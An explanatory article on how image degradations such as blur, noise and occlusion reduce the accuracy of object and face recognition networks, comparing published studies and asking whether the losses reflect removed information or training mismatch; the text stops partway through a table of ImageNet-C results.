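# How blur, noise and occlusion lower classifier accuracy, and whether the loss tracks the information removed

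## Classifiers, blur, noise and occlusion

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "dog", "truck" or the name of a particular person. Most are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples rather than following hand-written rules. The best classifiers make few errors on clear photographs but many more on photographs that are out of focus, grainy or partly hidden. This matters in uses such as surveillance, where poor pictures are common.

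Researchers study the problem by deliberately damaging good photographs. Any operation that makes an image worse is a degradation, and the setting that controls its strength is its severity. An early survey, *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (Dodge and Karam, 2016), tested networks that recognise objects. Another, *How Image Degradations Affect Deep CNN-based Face Recognition?* (Karahan, Yıldırım and colleagues, 2016), tested networks that recognise faces. The object networks coped well with file compression and low contrast, and the face networks coped well with shifts in colour. Blur and noise lowered the accuracy of both. The face networks also did badly under occlusion, where part of the picture is covered.

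The obvious explanation for the drop in accuracy is that a blurred or half-covered photograph contains less evidence of what it shows. Another possible explanation depends on how a classifier arrives at its answers.

### How a neural network classifies a photograph

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels. Each pixel of a colour picture holds three numbers, for red, green and blue, usually from 0 to 255 (some papers rescale them to between 0 and 1). A 224 by 224 pixel colour picture, a common input size, is therefore a list of 150,528 numbers. The network converts that list into one probability per class.

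It does so with simple units, neurons, which sit in layers. A neuron takes a list of input numbers x, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant b, and passes the total through a function φ:

output = φ(w · x + b)

In the networks that Dodge and Karam tested, φ leaves positive totals as they are and turns negative ones into zero. Without some such bend, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum. The early layers are convolutional, meaning that each neuron receives only a small patch of the picture and shares its weights with neurons at other positions, so that a layer amounts to a set of small filters sliding across the image. One filter may respond to vertical edges, another to a fine texture. Later layers take these responses as their input, and the last layer produces one score z(k) for each class k. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores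 into probabilities that add up to one:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j)), with the sum running over all classes j

The class with the highest probability is the network's answer.

To set the network's weights, a training program feeds it a batch of labelled photographs and computes an error, which is high when the network gave the correct classes low probabilities. The backpropagation algorithm then works backwards through the layers to find whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error. The program adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process over many passes through the data. The networks in Dodge and Karam's study have between 7 million and 138 million adjustable numbers and were trained on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The resulting weights suit photographs like those in ImageNet,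 but nothing in the procedure directly controls what the network does with other kinds of pictures.

### Accuracy and chance level

Accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly. Papers on ImageNet often report both top-1 accuracy, which counts only the classifier's most probable class, and top-5 accuracy, which accepts the correct class anywhere among the five most probable. Top-5 accuracy is used because many photographs contain more than one object, but the label names only one.

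An accuracy figure means little without the chance level, which is the accuracy of random guessing. With K equally frequent classes, chance is 1/K, so for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet it is 0.1% (0.5% for top-5). Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, merged part of ImageNet into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, chair and bottle, so that people could take the same test. Chance in that test is 6.25%. An accuracy of 12% would therefore be 120 times chance with the 1,000 classes but about twice chance with the 16 categories. The classes must be equally frequent in the test set, because otherwise a program could beat 1/K by always naming the most common one. Dodge and Karam met this condition by drawing ten photographs from each of the 1,000 categories.

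For vision-language models, which take an image and a text question and answer in text, accuracy without the image is a better baseline than 1/K, because the wording of a multiple-choice question can give away part of the answer. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, therefore also tested models without the images. One model, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 90.2% on a set of questions about pictures with the images and about 42% without them. On a harder, exam-like set with ten options per question, it scored 35.2% with images and about 24% without, well above the 10% expected from blind guessing.

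### Three operations on pixels

**Blur** replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. In a Gaussian blur the weights follow a bell curve. If I(x, y) is the value of the pixel at column x and row y, the blurred value is

I′(x, y) = Σ G(u, v) · I(x − u, y − v), where G(u, v) = exp(−(u² + v²) / 2σ²) / Z

The sum runs over the offsets u and v to neighbouring pixels, and Z makes the weights add up to one. The severity setting is σ, the width of the bell in pixels. A neighbour at distance σ counts about 61% as much as the centre pixel, and one at distance 3σ about 1%. Blur reduces the contrast of fine detail most. With σ = 3, smooth stripes that repeat every 10 pixels keep about 17% of their contrast, while stripes that repeat every 40 pixels keep about 90%.

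The same σ does not always produce the same amount of blur. Three pixels span a larger fraction of a thumbnail than of a full-sized photograph. Software also has to cut off the Gaussian at some distance from its centre. Dodge and Karam used a window 4σ wide in total, whereas Geirhos and colleagues cut it off at 4σ from the centre, which blurs slightly more at the same σ.

**Noise** changes pixels at random. Additive noise gives each pixel its own random number n:

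I′(x, y) = I(x, y) + n(x, y)

Clipping sets values that leave the permitted range to the nearest limit. In Gaussian noise, n is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero, and severity is the standard deviation. Papers often write σ for this too, although here it measures brightness rather than distance. In uniform noise, n is equally likely to take any value between −w and w, and severity is w.

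Before adding noise, Geirhos and colleagues converted their photographs to grey and reduced the contrast to 30%, which put all pixel values between 0.35 and 0.65. Noise up to w = 0.35 therefore never needed clipping, but at their strongest setting, w = 0.9, clipping affected 44.4% of pixels. The reduced contrast also makes the test harder than the noise setting alone suggests, because the same noise is larger relative to the contrast in the picture.

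Salt-and-pepper noise works by replacement. With probability p a pixel turns black or white, and otherwise it keeps its value exactly:

I′(x, y) = black or white with probability p; I(x, y) with probability 1 − p

Severity is p, the expected share of pixels lost. Karahan and colleagues set it indirectly, by drawing a number between 0 and 255 for each pixel and comparing it with a parameter between 2 and 10. They write that a pixel turns white if its number is above the parameter, which would erase nearly the whole picture. The threshold for white was presumably 255 minus the parameter, in which case the noise replaced roughly 2% to 8% of pixels.

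**Occlusion** overwrites a region with a constant. Let M(x, y) be 1 inside the region and 0 outside it:

I′(x, y) = g if M(x, y) = 1; I(x, y) if M(x, y) = 0

Severity is the share of the image that the region covers. Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026), in *OASIC*, use this definition with g = 127, a middle grey, and cover up to 90% of the image. Karahan and colleagues instead placed dark shapes over particular parts of the face, such as the nose or the area around the eyes, so their occlusions differ in position as well as size. *OccRob* (2023), on methods for proving that a network withstands occlusion, distinguishes a uniform occluder from one whose pixels vary in colour. Gijzen and colleagues found that cut-outs of foliage or rubble lowered accuracy more than plain grey did, so a constant filling better isolates the effect of covering part of the image.

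The studies chose quite different ranges of severity:

| Degradation and setting | Karahan and colleagues | Dodge and Karam | Geirhos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur, σ in pixels | 1 to 5 | 1 to 9 | 1 to 40 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation (scale 0–255) | 10 to 50 | 10 to 100 | not tested |
| Uniform noise, w (scale 0–1) | not tested | not tested | 0.03 to 0.9 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise, share of pixels | about 2% to 8% | not tested | 10% to 95% |
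| Occlusion | five coverings of face parts | not tested | not tested |

A later convention replaces these physical settings with a level number. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test set of object photographs with 15 kinds of degradation at five severities each. *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions*, a software package on PyPI, applies the same operations to any picture, with severity given as a whole number. These levels are convenient, but they have no common unit across kinds of degradation, so level 3 blur and level 3 noise can't be assumed equivalent.

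### The standard experiment and its curve

The usual experiment leaves the classifier alone and changes only its input. Dodge and Karam took four networks that others had already trained, selected 10,000 ImageNet photographs, and made copies of each at every severity of every degradation. They then recorded the accuracy at each step. If D(x, s) is image x after degradation at severity s, f is the classifier and y the correct label, then

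A(s) = share of test images for which f(D(x, s)) = y

and the drop is A(0) − A(s), where A(0) is the accuracy on the original pictures. Since the network and the photographs stay the same throughout, a change in accuracy can only come from the degradation. With 10,000 images the sampling error of each point is at most about half a percentage point, so small wiggles in the curve mean little.

A fixed classifier is one trained on ordinary images and tested unchanged on degraded ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the degradations in ImageNet-C and ask anyone who does so to declare it. Ordinary images can still have flaws. ImageNet consists of JPEG files, which have already lost some detail to compression, and two of Dodge and Karam's four networks had small random colour changes in their training data.

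As severity increases, accuracy often stays nearly flat at first, then falls steeply, then levels off. It stays flat at first because accuracy depends only on which class the classifier ranks first. In the example photographs that Dodge and Karam examined, the probability of the correct class shrank as quality fell, but a fall from 0.9 to 0.5 doesn't change accuracy as long as no other class overtakes it. Suppose that each photograph has a threshold severity beyond which the classifier gets it wrong. Accuracy at a given severity is then the share of photographs that have not yet reached their threshold. If most thresholds lie close together, accuracy drops steeply in that range and slowly on either side.

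Some published curves show only part of the S. A series misses the upper part if its first level of severity already lowers accuracy, and the lower part if it stops too early. The spacing of the steps also affects how the curve looks. Geirhos and colleagues used blur widths that included 10, 15 and 40 pixels, and a plot that spaced these evenly would make the gap between 15 and 40 look no larger than the gap between 10 and 15.

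The bottom of the curve has a firmer explanation. Push any of these degradations far enough and all pictures become alike: an even grey, pure noise or a blank rectangle. The classifier's output can then no longer depend on the class. Let q(k) be the share of images to which it gives answer k. With K equally frequent classes, a fraction 1/K of those images will belong to class k by luck, so the accuracy is

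Σ q(k) · (1/K) = 1/K

because the shares q(k) add up to one. The result is the same however lopsided the answers are. Geirhos and colleagues found that one network, ResNet-152, labelled almost everything "bottle" under strong uniform noise. A program that always answered "bottle" would be right about every bottle and wrong about everything else, which on their balanced test comes to 6.25%.

It would also score 6.25% on sharp photographs, so accuracy at chance level does not prove that the images have become useless. In *Classification of Occluded Objects using Fast Recurrent Processing* (2015), a network classified small photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, after the experimenters had filled the middle of each picture with zeros. Accuracy had fallen to chance level by the time the blank area reached 50% of the picture, even though the outer half was still intact.

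All of these degradations are blind to the classifier's weaknesses, unlike adversarial perturbations, which an attacker computes for the very purpose of causing errors.

That leaves two explanations for the drop in accuracy. One is information loss, which occurs because the degraded image contains less information about its class, meaning that the statistical link between image and label is weaker. No classifier could avoid this part of the drop. The other is mismatch loss, which occurs because the classifier wasn't trained on images of this kind.

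## How much accuracy face recognition loses

The networks that Karahan and colleagues tested picked the right person out of 4,249 in 52% to 77% of attempts on clear photographs, but in less than 6% on the noisiest versions of the same photographs. These figures alone can't separate information loss from mismatch loss. Comparing several networks on identical images helps separate the two, because if one network still recognises the faces, the images must still contain enough information to identify them.

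### Finding one face among 4,249

A face recogniser usually has to deal with people who weren't in its training data, so it can't just pick a class from a fixed list. Developers get round this by training a network to classify faces and then ignoring its last layer. The numbers from an earlier layer form a feature vector, which serves as a description of the face, and two photographs of one person should give similar vectors. Karahan and colleagues took 4,096 numbers per face from the networks AlexNet and VGG-Face and 1,024 from GoogLeNet. They compared two vectors a and b by their cosine similarity:

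cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

AlexNet and GoogLeNet had already been trained to recognise objects on ImageNet, and the team trained them further on about 530,000 photographs of 10,770 people. VGG-Face was already trained on faces. The paper mentions training on degraded images only as a possible future remedy, so all three count as fixed classifiers.

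The test photographs came from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard collection. The gallery held one clean photograph of each of 4,249 people. Another 3,143 photographs of people in the gallery served as probes, and the team degraded only these. For each probe, the program ranks the gallery by similarity. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of probes for which the top-ranked photograph shows the right person, and rank-5 accuracy is the share for which the top five include that person. Random guessing would give a rank-1 accuracy of 1/4,249, or about 0.02%. Without any degradation, rank-1 accuracy was 77.12% for GoogLeNet, 70.13% for VGG-Face and 51.76% for AlexNet.

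A gallery of this size is unforgiving. Suppose that any given wrong face has one chance in 10,000 of being more similar to the probe than the right face is. With 4,248 wrong faces, and treating them as independent, the right one comes first with probability

(1 − 0.0001)^4248 ≈ 65%

If a degradation raises that chance to one in 1,000, rank-1 accuracy falls to about 1.4%. On a test with one wrong face to choose from, accuracy would fall only from 99.99% to 99.9%. The size of an accuracy drop therefore depends on the task as well as on the image.

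### Blur, noise and colour

Karahan and colleagues tested a median filter as well as Gaussian blur. The filter replaces each pixel with the middle value in a square 3 to 9 pixels wide. Accuracy fell steeply as the blur increased, though they report the results only as curves.

The tests used both Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise. For one sample face, GoogLeNet's similarity score between the probe and a clean gallery photograph of the same person fell from 0.78 without noise to 0.57 with Gaussian noise at a standard deviation of 20, and to 0.18 at 50, the strongest setting. A probe is misidentified only when another face in the gallery scores higher than the right one, which happened for more than 94% of probes at the strongest noise. On the same images, VGG-Face lost accuracy more slowly under Gaussian noise than the other two networks.

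Colour changes lowered accuracy much less. The team added between 20 and 100 to the red, green or blue values, or shifted the colour balance by 5% to 30%. GoogLeNet started about seven points ahead of VGG-Face and fell to its level under the largest shift in colour balance, which implies a loss of about seven points or more. Adding a constant to one colour removes little information, because it is easy to reverse except where pixels have hit the upper limit of 255. It also creates little mismatch, because ordinary photographs vary in colour with the lighting. The result therefore fits both explanations.

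Changes in contrast give clearer evidence, because accuracy fell more when they removed more information. The team multiplied all pixel values by factors from 0.2 to 2.0, and the networks coped well with darkened faces but less well with brightened ones. Multiplying by 0.2 keeps about 50 distinct brightness levels, while multiplying by 2 turns every value from 128 upwards into 255, which erases all detail in the lighter half of the range.

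### Covering parts of the face

For occlusion, Karahan and colleagues located the parts of each face automatically and blacked some of them out. Rank-1 accuracy was as follows:

| Covered part | GoogLeNet | VGG-Face | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.12% | 70.13% | 51.76% |
| Mouth | 54.66% | 37.03% | 21.95% |
| Everything below the nose ("scarf") | 52.52% | 41.50% | 20.00% |
| Nose | 35.59% | 20.70% | 20.32% |
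| Eyes, with dark ellipses ("sunglasses") | 31.18% | 25.94% | 11.85% |
| Eye region including eyebrows | 6.80% | 6.33% | 2.97% |

The position of the covering matters more than its size. A rectangle over the eyes and eyebrows lowered GoogLeNet's accuracy by 70 points, while blacking out the whole lower face lowered it by 25. The paper doesn't report how many pixels each covering took up, so readers can't calculate the loss per unit of area from this table, but the strip across the eyes was probably smaller than the area below the nose.

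The scarf covers everything the mouth patch does, assuming that the patch stays below the nose, so the two can be compared without knowing their exact areas. The scarf's additional black area lowered GoogLeNet's accuracy by only two points, and VGG-Face did better with the scarf (41.50%) than with just the mouth covered (37.03%). Covering more of a face can't add information about whose it is. Anyone with the mouth-covered photographs could black out the rest of the lower face, run VGG-Face on the result and get 41.50%, so an ideal classifier must be at least that accurate on the mouth-covered photographs. Therefore at least 4.5 of the 33 points that VGG-Face lost with the mouth covered were not due to lost information. The sampling error on each figure is below one point, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

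Besides hiding skin, the black patch adds sharp edges that no face has, and these may lower accuracy because the filters in a network's early layers respond to edges. A rectangle over the mouth adds four such edges within the face, whereas a scarf adds one main edge. Some of the 70 points lost when the eye region is covered may also come from the patch rather than the missing eyes.

### Two explanations that the experiment did not test

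Karahan and colleagues suggest that blur lowers accuracy because it removes edges and smooths colour transitions, which removes texture the networks rely on. Blur does reduce fine contrast, but the experiment didn't vary how much the networks relied on texture, so it can't confirm that this is why accuracy fell. The explanation also wouldn't work for noise, which adds fine detail.

They also remark that people can still easily recognise the faces at the noise level where the networks' accuracy falls below 6%. If so, most of that loss would be mismatch loss. Their evidence is a row of pictures of one sample face at increasing noise. A reader who looks at the last picture has just seen the clean one, so recognising the face is far easier than finding the person among 4,249 strangers. The remark may well be right, but the paper does not measure human accuracy.

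### Comparing two photographs

Many applications need only verification, which means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. The system answers yes if their similarity exceeds a threshold. In *Strengths and Weaknesses of Deep Learning Models for Face Recognition*, Grm, Štruc and colleagues (2017) tested four networks on LFW verification. Noise, blur, missing pixels and changes in brightness lowered performance, while compression had a limited effect.

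A later study allows a direct comparison of networks on the same degraded images. Majumdar, Mittal and colleagues (2021), in *Unravelling the Effect of Image Distortions for Biased Prediction*, tested four ready-made networks on portraits from a collection called MORPH. They degraded one photograph in each pair and left the other clean. They set the threshold so that the system wrongly accepted 1% of pairs showing different people. Their "accuracy" is evidently the share of same-person pairs that the system accepted, since ordinary accuracy on a balanced set of pairs could hardly fall to 3.66%. On that reading, chance level is 1%. For men, three of the networks scored:

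| Degradation | LightCNN-29 | ResNet50 | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.00% | 98.27% | 99.90% |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 4 | 84.70% | 52.27% | 81.07% |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 40 | 99.63% | 79.40% | 94.10% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise, 9% of pixels | 98.26% | 55.60% | 3.66% |
| Eyes covered | 98.13% | 52.26% | 96.06% |
| Mouth covered | 99.96% | 97.93% | 99.76% |

With salt-and-pepper noise replacing 9% of pixels, ArcFace almost completely failed, yet LightCNN-29 still matched over 98% of the same pairs. Almost none of ArcFace's loss can therefore be due to missing information. The same is true of most of the accuracy ResNet50 lost when the eyes were covered. ArcFace performed well with covered eyes, and ResNet50 kept more than half its accuracy under the noise, so neither network was weaker on both tests.

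Blur is a less clear case, because even LightCNN-29 lost 15 points at σ = 4, and some or all of that loss could be due to missing information. At σ = 3 it still scored 98.83%, while the fourth network, SENet50, scored 74.00%. So the texture removed by a blur of σ = 3 was not essential for recognising these people, even if SENet50 depended on it. But MORPH portraits are taken in controlled conditions, so the result may not hold for the more varied photographs in LFW.

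### Detecting faces, and differences between groups

A system has to detect a face before it can recognise it, and degradation can interfere with detection too. *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (Dooley, Wei and colleagues, 2022) applied the 15 degradations from Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet-C benchmark to faces. It tested only detection, which means drawing a box around each face without identifying anyone. ImageNet-C itself consists of object photographs, though Hendrycks and Dietterich are sometimes credited with results on faces.

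They made 75 degraded copies of each of 66,662 photographs from four collections, one for every combination of degradation and severity, for a total of 5,066,312 images including the originals. They ran all of them through commercial detectors from Amazon, Microsoft and Google and three academic ones (MogFace, TinaFace and YOLO5Face). Since the collections lacked reliable hand-drawn face boxes, they scored each detector against its own output on the clean photograph. The score, average precision, is high if the boxes stay where they were. It measures change rather than correctness, so missing a face in both versions would not lower a detector's score.

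The most harmful degradation depended on the collection. On Adience, which contains cropped faces, five of the six detectors did worst on some form of noise. On two other collections, all six did worst on zoom blur, which imitates a camera moving quickly towards its subject. Zoom blur smears a face outwards and probably shifts the detector's box, so part of this loss may come from shifted boxes around faces the detector still found.

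Dooley and colleagues also compared groups of people. Degradation disturbed detection more for masculine-presenting people in 19 of the 24 combinations of detector and collection, and more for feminine-presenting people in 4, with no difference in the other. Older people fared worse than middle-aged people throughout. In the only collection with skin-type labels, all six detectors were less stable on darker skin, although this gap disappeared in dim lighting. The commercial detectors did better overall than the academic ones, but their performance was not consistently more equal across groups. The team suggests that the gender gap may arise because hair affects the apparent size of the head, but it had no data to test this.

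In face recognition, Majumdar and colleagues found the opposite gender gap. LightCNN-29 matched nearly all pairs for both sexes on clean photographs, but with a blur of σ = 4 it matched 84.70% of men's pairs and 72.27% of women's. When the nose was covered, ArcFace's match rate fell to 92.40% for men and 74.96% for women, and testing only on clean photographs would not have revealed either gap.

Brightness affected some groups much more than others. When the team doubled all pixel values, ArcFace matched 85.50% of pairs showing dark-skinned people but only 43.83% of those showing light-skinned people. This is probably because lighter skin starts closer to the maximum pixel value, so its detail is clipped first. If so, the same setting removed more information from light-skinned faces. It is less clear why blur affects women more. Majumdar and colleagues mapped where the network responded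 most strongly, and under blur this area moved from the eyes to the mouth for women and from the nose to the eyes for men. The mouth is less useful for telling people apart, which would explain the gap, but the printed maps are examples and not a systematic test.

### More recent recognisers

The broadest test of newer systems is by Kang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *OODFace*, a benchmark that its developers revised in 2025. It covers 20 kinds of degradation at five severities each and 19 openly available networks. On LFW the task is again verification, but here accuracy counts both kinds of pair and chance level is 50%. The following figures are averages over the five severities:

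| Network (year) | Clean | Defocus blur | Gaussian noise | Salt-and-pepper noise | Random occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (2015) | 99.23% | 94.30% | 87.84% | 76.74% | 93.74% |
| ArcFace (2019) | 99.50% | 88.31% | 93.21% | 88.90% | 94.58% |
| AdaFace (2022) | 99.83% | 87.34% | 87.68% | 87.13% | 98.43% |
| TopoFR (2024) | 99.78% | 85.53% | 82.18% | 70.70% | 98.10% |

The four networks are within 0.6 points of each other on clean photographs but 18 points apart under salt-and-pepper noise, so at least 18 of the 29 points that TopoFR lost were avoidable. The newer networks handle occlusion better than FaceNet does, but TopoFR, the most recent, is worse than FaceNet on blur and on both kinds of noise. The networks differ in design and training data as well as age, so the table doesn't show what caused these differences. ArcFace is the most accurate under salt-and-pepper noise here,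 but in the earlier study it was the network whose accuracy collapsed. The two teams used different photographs and possibly different trained versions of the network, which is a reason not to treat robustness as a fixed property of a named method.

In Kang and colleagues' tests, defocus blur lowered AdaFace's accuracy by 12.5 points, a quarter of the way down to chance (50%). Their figures seem inconsistent with their description of the effect as negligible for most models.

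Kang and colleagues also tested three commercial services, from Aliyun, iFLYTEK and Tencent, which often refused to answer because they detected no face. Under Gaussian noise, Aliyun's service rejected 89.96% of cases and Tencent's 48.87%. On the cases they accepted, the two were right 99.17% and 95.94% of the time. The team's overall score counts every refusal as an error, which lowers these figures to 9.95% and 49.05%. A refusal is as bad as an error for someone locked out of a building, but in a police search a wrong match is much worse than a refusal. The services' results aren't comparable with those for the 19 networks, which always had to give an answer and didn't have to detect faces, because the team had located and aligned the faces before degrading the images.

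Repairing the image before recognition sometimes improves accuracy. Kang and colleagues tested three restoration programs, which try to reconstruct a clean face. Accuracy rose under noise, mainly for the weaker networks, but fell under some other degradations. These programs work only from the degraded image, so they can't recover evidence it no longer contains. Any accuracy they restore must therefore have been mismatch loss.

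The team also tested four vision-language models on degraded faces. GPT-4o-mini scored 98.98%, Qwen-VL-Plus 87.76%, LLaVA-NeXT 52.04% and InternVL2.5 50.00%, which is chance level. All four percentages fit a test of only 98 cases, which would make them rough estimates. These models and the newest of the recognisers date from 2024, and later systems may behave differently.

The results so far concern one degradation at a time, but a real surveillance picture may be blurred, noisy and badly exposed at once. *Analyzing the Effect of Combined Degradations on Face Recognition* (2024) reports that, in verification tests on LFW, combined degradations lowered accuracy significantly even when each had a negligible effect alone. The flat start of the accuracy curve helps to explain this. One mild degradation can move a score close to the decision threshold without changing the outcome, and a second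 can then push it across.

### Faces that no system could recognise

Some images are too degraded for any recogniser, however good, to identify the person. Deng, Xiong and colleagues, in *Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition* (2023), point out that an image can contain enough information to show that there is a face but too little to show whose it is. Deciding whether there is a face takes at most one bit of information, whereas picking out one of 4,249 equally likely people takes log₂(4,249), or about 12 bits. A degraded image may still provide the one bit when it no longer provides the twelve.

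Researchers took 10,000 face images, degraded 1,000 of them with blur, low resolution, occlusion and other operations, and grouped a network's feature vectors for all the images by similarity. Regardless of how they had been degraded, the unrecognisable faces formed a single large group far from the recognisable ones, rather than each falling between the people it could be. The network had not learned this from examples, since its training data consisted mostly of recognisable faces.

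For a recogniser this is dangerous, because unrecognisable photographs of two different people will look like a match. Deng and colleagues turned it into a warning signal. If f is the feature vector of a photograph and u the average vector of the unrecognisable group, both scaled to length one, its recognisability score is

e = 1 − u · f

The researchers treated a pair as a non-match when either photograph scored below 0.60. On a benchmark that allows only one false match per 100,000 comparisons, this cut the share of same-person pairs that the system missed from 45.40% to 18.85%. Removing the false matches between poor images presumably lets the system use a lower similarity threshold and accept more genuine pairs.

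A low score shows that one network can't tell the people apart, but it doesn't prove that the information has gone, because the score comes from that network's feature vectors. Another network might still succeed, as LightCNN-29 did with the noisy portraits on which ArcFace failed. A face is unrecognisable for every possible system only if the photograph would be just as likely whichever person it showed. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that recognisability depends on the observer, whether a person or an algorithm, and they judged by eye which artificially degraded faces were bad enough to count.

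## How much accuracy object recognition loses

Dodge and Karam found that object recognition also loses accuracy steeply, but only under some degradations. Objects might be easier than faces to recognize in a damaged photograph because they differ more. All faces share the same layout, so telling 4,249 people apart depends on small differences, while a truck and a teapot have far less in common.

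### Blur and noise against compression and contrast

Their four networks differ mainly in depth. The Caffe Reference Model, a version of the 2012 network AlexNet, and VGG-CNN-S each have 8 layers with weights, VGG-16 has 16 and GoogLeNet has 22. Besides blur and noise, the experiment covered two kinds of file compression, JPEG and JPEG2000, and reduced contrast. To reduce contrast, Dodge and Karam blended each photograph with a plain grey one:

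I′(x, y) = a · I(x, y) + (1 − a) · g

Here g is the grey value, and a runs between 1 (the original) and 0 (plain grey) in steps of 0.1.

Even moderate blur lowered the accuracy of all four networks significantly. Under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 90, their accuracy averaged less than 20%. VGG-16 and GoogLeNet lost accuracy more slowly under noise than the two shallower networks, possibly because extra layers let them learn more features that noise doesn't disturb, though the networks also differ in other ways. JPEG compression had little effect until the quality setting dropped below 10 out of 100. In one example, VGG-16 recognised a Persian cat after JPEG compression and at low contrast, but labelled it a toy poodle after a blur of σ = 2 and a chow-chow after light noise.

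The networks tolerate low contrast, as the information-loss explanation predicts. Blending an image with grey is reversible apart from rounding, and even at a = 0.1 about 26 of the 256 brightness levels remain.

The comparison between compression and noise is less fair than it looks. Dodge and Karam set the strength of JPEG2000 compression by its peak signal-to-noise ratio, which depends on the typical pixel error r (the root of the mean squared difference from the original):

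PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / r)

Accuracy began to fall when this ratio dropped below 30, which corresponds to r ≈ 8. The weakest noise in the study had a standard deviation of 10, so every noise setting changed the pixels more than that. The strongest noise, at 100, produced pixel errors about four times as large as those from the strongest JPEG2000 compression. The study therefore doesn't show that networks tolerate compression better than noise when the pixel errors are equally large.

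Dodge and Karam also examined how VGG-16's layers responded to the cat photograph. Blur barely changed the first layer's responses but clearly changed those of the last convolutional layer, so small early differences grew through the network. Noise already activated many filters in the first layer. This evidence comes from a single photograph, but it suggests blur and noise disrupt a network in different ways.

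### ImageNet-C

Results are hard to compare when each team chooses its own settings. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C as a shared test to stop researchers from changing the criteria or picking favourable results. It applies 75 combinations of degradation and severity to ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, producing 3.75 million images.

The 15 degradations fall into four groups:

- Noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise (which arises because light arrives in discrete units) and impulse noise (salt-and-pepper noise in colour).
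- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, elastic transformation (which stretches or squeezes small regions), pixelation and JPEG compression.

The degradations do not include plain occlusion, although snow and frost cover parts of the picture. Some, such as fog, vary at random from photograph to photograph. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the degraded images as JPEG files, so every noisy image is also slightly compressed.

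The paper gives no rule for choosing the five severities and describes their range only as "negligible to pulverizing". The steps may therefore be unequal within a single type of degradation, and they also lack a common unit across types.

The rules discourage training on the 15 degradations, because a good score would then overstate how well a network copes with unfamiliar ones. They allow training with cropping, mirroring and other distortions, such as uniform noise. Uniform noise resembles Gaussian noise, one of the 15, so the distinction between permitted and discouraged training is not clear. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra degradations for developers to tune their methods on: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (which imitates rain or mud on the lens) and a change in colour saturation.

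### Two error scores

Some degradations are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each network with AlexNet. Let E(s, c) be a network's top-1 error, the share of images it gets wrong, at severity s of degradation c. The corruption error is

CE(c) = Σ E(s, c) / Σ E_AlexNet(s, c)

with both sums running over the five severities. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

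A network can get a good mCE simply by being accurate on all images, clean ones included. The relative corruption error therefore counts only the errors that the degradation adds:

Relative CE(c) = Σ [E(s, c) − E_clean] / Σ [E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet, clean]

The relative mCE is again the average over the 15 degradations. The paper's formula omits the square brackets, but they are needed to reproduce the published scores.

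Take an invented network that gets 20% of clean photographs wrong, and round AlexNet's clean error from 43.5% to 40%. Suppose that their errors under Gaussian noise are:

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented network | 45% | 55% | 60% | 65% | 75% | 300 |
| AlexNet | 65% | 75% | 80% | 85% | 95% | 400 |

The corruption error is 300/400 = 75%. For the relative version, subtract the clean error five times from each sum:

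(300 − 5 × 20) / (400 − 5 × 40) = 200/200 = 100%

The invented network makes a quarter fewer errors than AlexNet, yet noise costs it exactly as much accuracy.

Now suppose that 11 other degradations give the same two scores, and that on the last three the network's error averages 30% and AlexNet's 60%. For those three, the corruption error is 30/60 = 50% and the relative corruption error is (30 − 20)/(60 − 40) = 50%. The final scores are

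mCE = (12 × 75 + 3 × 50) / 15 = 70%

relative mCE = (12 × 100 + 3 × 50) / 15 = 90%

### From AlexNet to ResNet

ResNet-50, from 2015, has a clean error of 23.9%, little more than half of AlexNet's 43.5%. Its mCE is 76.7%, so it also makes fewer errors on degraded images. But its relative mCE is 105.0%, slightly worse than AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that robustness itself had barely changed, and that newer networks did better on degraded images mostly because they did better on all images.

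Averaged over all 75 combinations of degradation and severity, AlexNet's accuracy fell from 56.5% to 21.1%, a loss of about 35 points, and ResNet-50's fell from 76.1% to about 39%, a loss of about 37 points. These figures are converted from the published scores.

The conclusion depends on counting the loss in percentage points. As a share of clean accuracy, AlexNet kept 37% and ResNet-50 kept 51%, which looks like a clear improvement. AlexNet also had less accuracy to lose. Its accuracy under impulse noise averaged only 7.7%, so it couldn't fall much further as the noise got stronger. This limits AlexNet's measured loss and raises the relative scores of the networks compared with it.

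The average of 105.0% also combines very different results:

| Degradation | AlexNet's average error | ResNet-50, CE | ResNet-50, relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 80% | 104% |
| Shot noise | 89.4% | 82% | 107% |
| Impulse noise | 92.3% | 83% | 107% |
| Defocus blur | 82.0% | 75% | 97% |
| Frosted glass blur | 82.6% | 89% | 126% |
| Motion blur | 78.6% | 78% | 107% |
| Zoom blur | 79.8% | 80% | 110% |
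| Snow | 86.7% | 78% | 101% |
| Frost | 82.7% | 75% | 97% |
| Fog | 81.9% | 66% | 79% |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 57% | 62% |
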